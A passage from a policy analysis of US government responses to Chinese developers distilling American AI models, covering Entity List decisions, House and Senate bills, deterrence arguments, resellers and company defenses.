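The panel was presumably the End-User Review Committee, which votes on listings. It may have approved listing DeepSeek for reasons unrelated to distillation. Its reasons could hardly have been the same for every company in the group, since CXMT makes memory chips. But the report suggests that DeepSeek stayed off the list because of diplomacy, not because the agencies thought the case against it was too weak.

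The same concern may have protected Moonshot, though this is only a reasonable inference. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, and each government suspended some of its export controls as a result. Asia-Pacific leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the Group of 20 in Florida in December. Adding one of China's best-known AI companies to the Entity List before those meetings could have disrupted them.

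China had also shown that it would retaliate against a US listing. On June 22, it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban also forbids people in other countries from transferring Chinese-made dual-use goods to those companies, much as the US rules cover reexports. China's Commerce Ministry said it was responding to an expansion of the US list of Chinese "military-industrial" companies, according to *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

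The ministry was probably referring to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits what the Defense Department can buy. If China retaliated over that list, US officials had good reason to expect a response to an Entity List entry for DeepSeek or Moonshot. Rare earths are a particular concern because American manufacturers depend heavily on Chinese supplies.

However, the truce did not stop the administration from taking other steps that Beijing disliked. It expanded the military list in June and blocked the five Chinese entities in October. In November, it restricted rented chips and listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but not Alibaba itself. These events better fit a narrower explanation, that the administration was willing to penalize intermediaries and lesser-known companies but avoided naming a leading Chinese AI developer.

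The government may have other reasons for sparing Moonshot. It may still be investigating the Thai servers. Officials may also have decided that the November chip rule would hurt Moonshot more than a listing would, since Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. Amazon was also selling access to K3 by late September, so blocking sanctions on Moonshot would have disrupted an American company's business. No public reporting shows how much any of these reasons mattered.

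### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill 43–0 on April 22, but that does not guarantee a vote of the full House. In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed a version of that act every year for more than six decades, so members often try to attach bills that might not pass on their own.

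Huizenga's amendment, as filed with the U.S. House of Representatives, would have added the whole bill to the defense act as a new Division E. Members filed more than 300 amendments, and the House could vote only on those the Rules Committee selected. According to the House Rules Committee, the House rejected the first set of terms for debating the act 198–224 on June 30, then accepted a second set 214–211 on July 21. The House had passed the act by July 23, when the Republican leadership celebrated the vote in the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

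Representative Keith Self proposed adding H.R. 5853, the bill to raise civil penalties for export violations, which the Foreign Affairs Committee had also approved unanimously in April. The Rules Committee did not select his proposal, but it did select an amendment that added a separate bill about land for an Army proving ground in Arizona. This does not settle what happened to Huizenga's amendment, but it shows that unanimous support in the Foreign Affairs Committee did not guarantee that an export control measure would be selected.

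The version that matters now is the compromise between the House and Senate, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. None of its nine divisions is named after Huizenga's bill, and Division E is now a State Department authorization act.

Huizenga therefore did not get the separate division he asked for. The list of divisions doesn't rule out a shorter version of his bill elsewhere in the act. The most likely places would be Division E, which covers foreign affairs, or Division I, titled "Other Matters."

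If the defense act does not include the bill, Congress has little time left to pass it another way. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills, including the Senate's BLADE Act, expire then. Supporters would have to introduce new bills and start again in committee.

Another proposal in Congress, a bipartisan bill announced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering distillation attacks and would bring companies together to work on cyber defense (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation. Guidance would probably face less resistance than sanctions because it would not require the administration to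 confront Beijing.

The November joint House report supports penalties as well as defenses. One of its five groups of recommendations, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction," takes up about a page, while the group on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses takes up about five. The other three cover building American alternatives to Chinese models, tracking where Chinese models are used, and setting long-term rules with allies.

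### Would either bill have forced a penalty?

FDD Action, which endorsed the House bill in June, says the bill would make attackers "eligible" for the Entity List and blocking sanctions. Many are already eligible under the government's existing powers. The administration seems not to have used those powers against DeepSeek and Moonshot more because it lacked the will than because it lacked the authority. The important difference between the bills is therefore how much freedom each would leave an administration to wait.

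| | Existing powers | House bill | Senate's BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of attackers | Optional | Required | Required |
| Entity List | An agency may propose a company, and the committee then votes | The committee must vote but may say no | BIS must list identified offenders |
| Blocking sanctions | Optional | Optional | Required for identified offenders |
| How the president could hold off | Take no action | Decline to block, and have agencies vote against listing | Waive the penalty and explain why to Congress |

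By Stan's account, a panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List by June, but the listing did not follow. The House bill would allow the same outcome. Its main requirement for the Entity List is a committee vote, and it sets no deadline for BIS to publish an addition after the committee approves it, so an administration could hold the vote on time and leave the result unpublished.

The BLADE Act would make it harder to spare DeepSeek to protect the trade truce. If the act had been in force and Commerce had identified the company as an offender, Trump could still have issued a waiver, but he would have had to give Congress a reason.

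Both bills would leave the administration some discretion, because Commerce must first identify the offenders. Under the House text, the department would determine "which, if any" companies have carried out attacks. If it wanted to avoid a dispute with Beijing, it could demand very strong evidence before naming a Chinese developer, or name only obscure ones. Leaving out Moonshot would be harder, because the White House has already accused it in public.

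## Would the penalties reduce copying?

The penalties would probably deter some Chinese developers from distilling American models, mainly those with foreign customers or investors to lose. They would have less effect on developers that are already cut off, or on the resellers who supply the accounts. American companies' own defenses have achieved more so far, although Moonshot reportedly responded by distilling other American models instead.

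### The case for deterrence

A developer that distills an American model without permission gains useful training data and, if caught, mostly just loses some accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost." Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, told Johnson that China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5 to 10 percent as much. His figures are rough, but they illustrate the incentive to copy.

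American companies can't do much to change that incentive. They can close accounts, but Anthropic found that others replaced them within hours. Prosecutors could charge the people responsible, but would have trouble bringing anyone from China to court. Supporters therefore want the government to impose sanctions that would make extraction attacks "cost more than they yield," as FDD Action puts it.

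For this to work, a company must also be able to avoid further penalties by stopping. Just Security recommends that the government announce in advance its conditions for avoiding them, such as a verifiable promise to end the campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent accounts. If a listed developer kept distilling, the president could bar American cloud companies from renting it computing power for training. The president could also block the executives, researchers and account sellers involved before blocking the company itself.

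Warnings alone do not seem to deter copying. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. If Anthropic is right, this campaign was larger than the three it disclosed in February combined. It began on April 22, the day the House committee approved the bill, and continued until June 5, six weeks after the White House promised to look into penalties.

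### How much do developers gain?

The more distillation contributes to Chinese models, the more risk developers will accept to continue it. A modest penalty might stop it if it contributes little, but then stopping it would not slow Chinese AI much.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

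Experiments confirm that distillation can help small models a lot. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on step-by-step reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It then tested the model on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH):

| What the small model learned from | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
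| No extra training | 1% | 1% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3% | 11% |
| Commercial models' reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The gain was very large on the easy problems and modest on the hard ones. But Kimi K3 has roughly 900 times as many parameters as the model in the experiment, so we cannot infer from these results how much Moonshot would gain.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to estimate how much distillation helps whole companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller, but not eliminate it. It calls the evidence "patchy" because much of it comes from a few tests and from models whose developers distilled them openly.

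Several people who build models think copying helps less than politicians suggest. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the much larger volumes that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve post-training. He still did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, partly because it is difficult to use one model's answers to improve another.

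Reinforcement learning is the main reason for this skepticism. In that phase of training, a model learns from its own attempts at a problem, which the developer must generate on chips it owns or rents. In *How distillation is used today*, written after K3's release, Lambert argued that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. Lambert also thought Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3, despite the White House's accusation.

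*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 to reason without examples from another model. American companies pay human experts to write such examples, and the essay argues that Chinese companies could do the same. Zyphra itself distills other models and Lambert builds open models, so both have reason to worry about a crackdown, but their technical argument is still persuasive.

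CNAS is more worried. It argues that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not run such large campaigns unless the campaigns worked. It also argues that China's industry for expert training data is small, which suggests that Chinese developers rely on American models instead. This is good evidence that distillation is useful, but not that it is decisive. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

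The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 comes closest to a real-world test. Better defenses against distillation reportedly caused part of the delay, which is evidence against the view that distillation barely matters. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November. This fits the prediction in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) that ending distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, which would be worst for independent laboratories because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

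### What would a penalized developer lose?

The threat of being added to the Entity List means little to a company already on it, such as Zhipu. It also means less than it once did to other Chinese developers, because they can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips even without being listed.

Supporters can reply that blocking would still hurt. Moonshot earns money through Amazon and hopes to sell shares to the public. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States, as Anthropic reminded lawmakers. Such companies have much more to lose than a developer that sells only in China. The threat is probably most effective before the government carries it out, because a company on the Entity List can be removed only by a unanimous vote and has no assurance that giving up distillation would be enough.

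Another objection is that penalties push developers toward Chinese chips, which leaves the government with less to threaten them with later. Developers were already making that shift, with encouragement from Beijing, so more listings might not speed it up much. The shift will also take time. Epoch AI thinks export controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production will probably keep the computing gap from narrowing much in the next two or three years.

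Taking away a developer's chips could also give it more reason to distill. Lambert describes using American models as one of the few ways for a company with more money than chips to get extra computing power. Similarly, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can ask an American model a hard question once and keep using the answer for training.

IAPS emphasizes the opposite effect, that a shortage of advanced chips hinders distillers because they need those chips to use the answers they collect. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger. A mild shortage might increase distillation, while a severe one could leave a developer unable to train on what it had copied.

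### Copying through other companies

A listed developer can set up a new company to continue the restricted work. According to Just Security, the risk intelligence firm Kharon found that listed Chinese technology companies had created new subsidiaries within weeks. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, blocking sanctions address this problem better than the Entity List does, because OFAC automatically blocks companies that a blocked developer owns.

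Independent resellers are harder to stop. CNAS reports that the top seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. Customers include students, professors and programmers, and some pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, according to Uren. The resellers would therefore still have customers even if every AI laboratory stopped distilling.

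Some resellers also sell Chinese model developers records of their customers' questions and the answers they received. A developer could train on those records without opening an account with an American company, which would make its role harder to prove.

CNAS wants BIS to put the resellers themselves on the Entity List. It expects some to return under new names, so it also recommends guidance to help American companies recognize them by their staff, equipment or payment channels. This would make the business more expensive. Uren doubts it would do much more, because the trade is so profitable.

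Penalties on one company also don't reach others that learn from its open-weight models. If Moonshot distilled Claude and published the resulting model, another Chinese developer could train on that model's answers without contacting Anthropic. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese think tank, argues in an analysis cited by Just Security that gains from a few laboratories are already spreading through China this way.

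Western companies learn from Chinese models too. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A later penalty on Moonshot would not undo that training.

This spread makes it more important to stop the first distiller, as supporters can argue. But the penalties would have to deter nearly every leading distiller, because any one of them could supply the rest by publishing its model.

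### Would developers believe the threat?

A company has little reason to stop distilling if it expects the government to penalize it anyway, or never to penalize anyone. Reliable evidence is therefore important, and much of the evidence against particular companies comes from the private records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the government listed a company by mistake, other developers would have reason to think that stopping does not protect them.

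More public evidence now comes from Reuters, which reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distilling American models had become common in Chinese industry. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. The documents do not establish who used fraudulent accounts. The House bill's assessment could help establish this if Commerce checked the companies' claims for itself.

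China's ability to retaliate makes the threat less believable. American AI companies sell little in China, so Just Security expects Beijing to restrict critical minerals instead. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Just Security recommends that the government tie each penalty to documented conduct, explain how a company could reverse it, and prepare for retaliation. Those steps might limit the damage, but a president could still decide not to punish Moonshot if doing so risked a shortage of rare-earth magnets.

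Diplomacy has produced little so far. In July 2026, Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne.

Just Security argues that optional sanctions would give the government more leverage in such talks. Once Commerce had identified a company and assembled the evidence, the president could offer to withhold sanctions if the company stopped copying.

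The argument for automatic penalties is that developers have good reason to doubt that an optional penalty would be imposed. Uren cites the reported decision not to add DeepSeek to the Entity List and expects the administration to keep putting trade relations first. An automatic penalty would make the consequences of getting caught clearer from the start.

Given that record, automatic penalties with a waiver, as in the Senate's BLADE Act, would probably deter more copying than the House version would. They would also increase the risk of retaliation.

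### Other ways to reduce copying

American companies have made distillation harder by checking who their customers are, looking for suspicious patterns of use and hiding their models' full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps only partly. In *The Distillation Game*, a small model still improved when trained on summaries of the reasoning, though less than when trained on the full reasoning.

A company also can't monitor everyone who uses its models. Amazon, for example, promises cloud customers that it will not share their requests or the models' answers with the companies whose models they use. And better defenses at one company can lead copiers to switch to another company's models, as Constantin said Moonshot did with Google's and Meta's.

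Companies could respond faster if they warned each other about suspicious accounts. They already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but worry that cooperation between competitors could violate antitrust law. Just Security and CNAS recommend that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. CNAS also recommends that the government clarify how the Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosure of customers' data, applies to these warnings.

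Antitrust guidance seems the best place to start. It would cost little, would not require confronting the Chinese government, and would be useful even if distillation matters less than feared.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 offers stronger penalties, but the government would have to show that a distiller stole trade secrets. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks such a case is unlikely to succeed, because a model gives the same kinds of answers to anyone with an account. Just Security also advises against starting with this law, because its sanctions would largely duplicate those available through the Entity List and IEEPA, but on weaker legal ground.

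Sokhansanj prefers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Breaking a model's terms of service generally doesn't violate the act, but a distiller might violate it by returning under a false identity after the owner has cut off its access. Sokhansanj also suggests that the government study whether distillation makes models significantly more dangerous before adopting harsher measures.

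Under the AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill announced in October 2026, the government's guidance would be voluntary and would focus on attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The guidance could help smaller developers, which may lack the staff to design their own defenses. The act would not punish anyone, so it could complement the House bill but not replace it.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson proposes banning terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American users, according to Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He considers distillation nearly impossible to stop and wants American open models to benefit from it. The proposal would make some unauthorized distillation legitimate, but model owners could lose some of the return on their investment.

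### Proposed changes to the House bill

IAPS supports the House bill but identifies four gaps:

| Gap | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|
| Antitrust and privacy concerns may stop companies from cooperating | Have Commerce investigate the legal barriers and recommend solutions |
| Commerce has no express permission to share companies' reports with other agencies | Allow confidential sharing within the government |
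| Federal agencies may still use models from entities of concern | Ban this, with exemptions for national security and research |
| The bill does not treat model extraction attacks as trade secret theft | Deem identified offenders to have taken part in activity connected to significant trade secret theft |

The information-sharing amendments would probably reduce copying the most because they would help companies and agencies find distillers. The antitrust amendment is cautious, though, since it would begin with a study. Just Security suggests Congress could use the bill to protect companies that share information.

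The ban on federal use would do little to deter distillation. Every developer based in China is an entity of concern under the bill, so a Chinese company would lose US government customers whether or not it had copied anything. A ban limited to identified attackers would give developers more reason to stop copying.

The trade secret amendment could make the House bill's penalties less optional. The 2022 law requires sanctions on each company named in its report unless the president grants a waiver, and the amendment would make it easier to name distillers in that report. But Sokhansanj warns that defining distillation as trade secret theft could eventually affect private lawsuits too, and give AI companies new power to stop competitors from learning from their models.

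IAPS also thinks annual updates for three years are too infrequent and end too soon, and would require them "at least annually for 5 years." Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, so with annual updates it could distill an American model, release the result and replace it before Commerce next reported to Congress.
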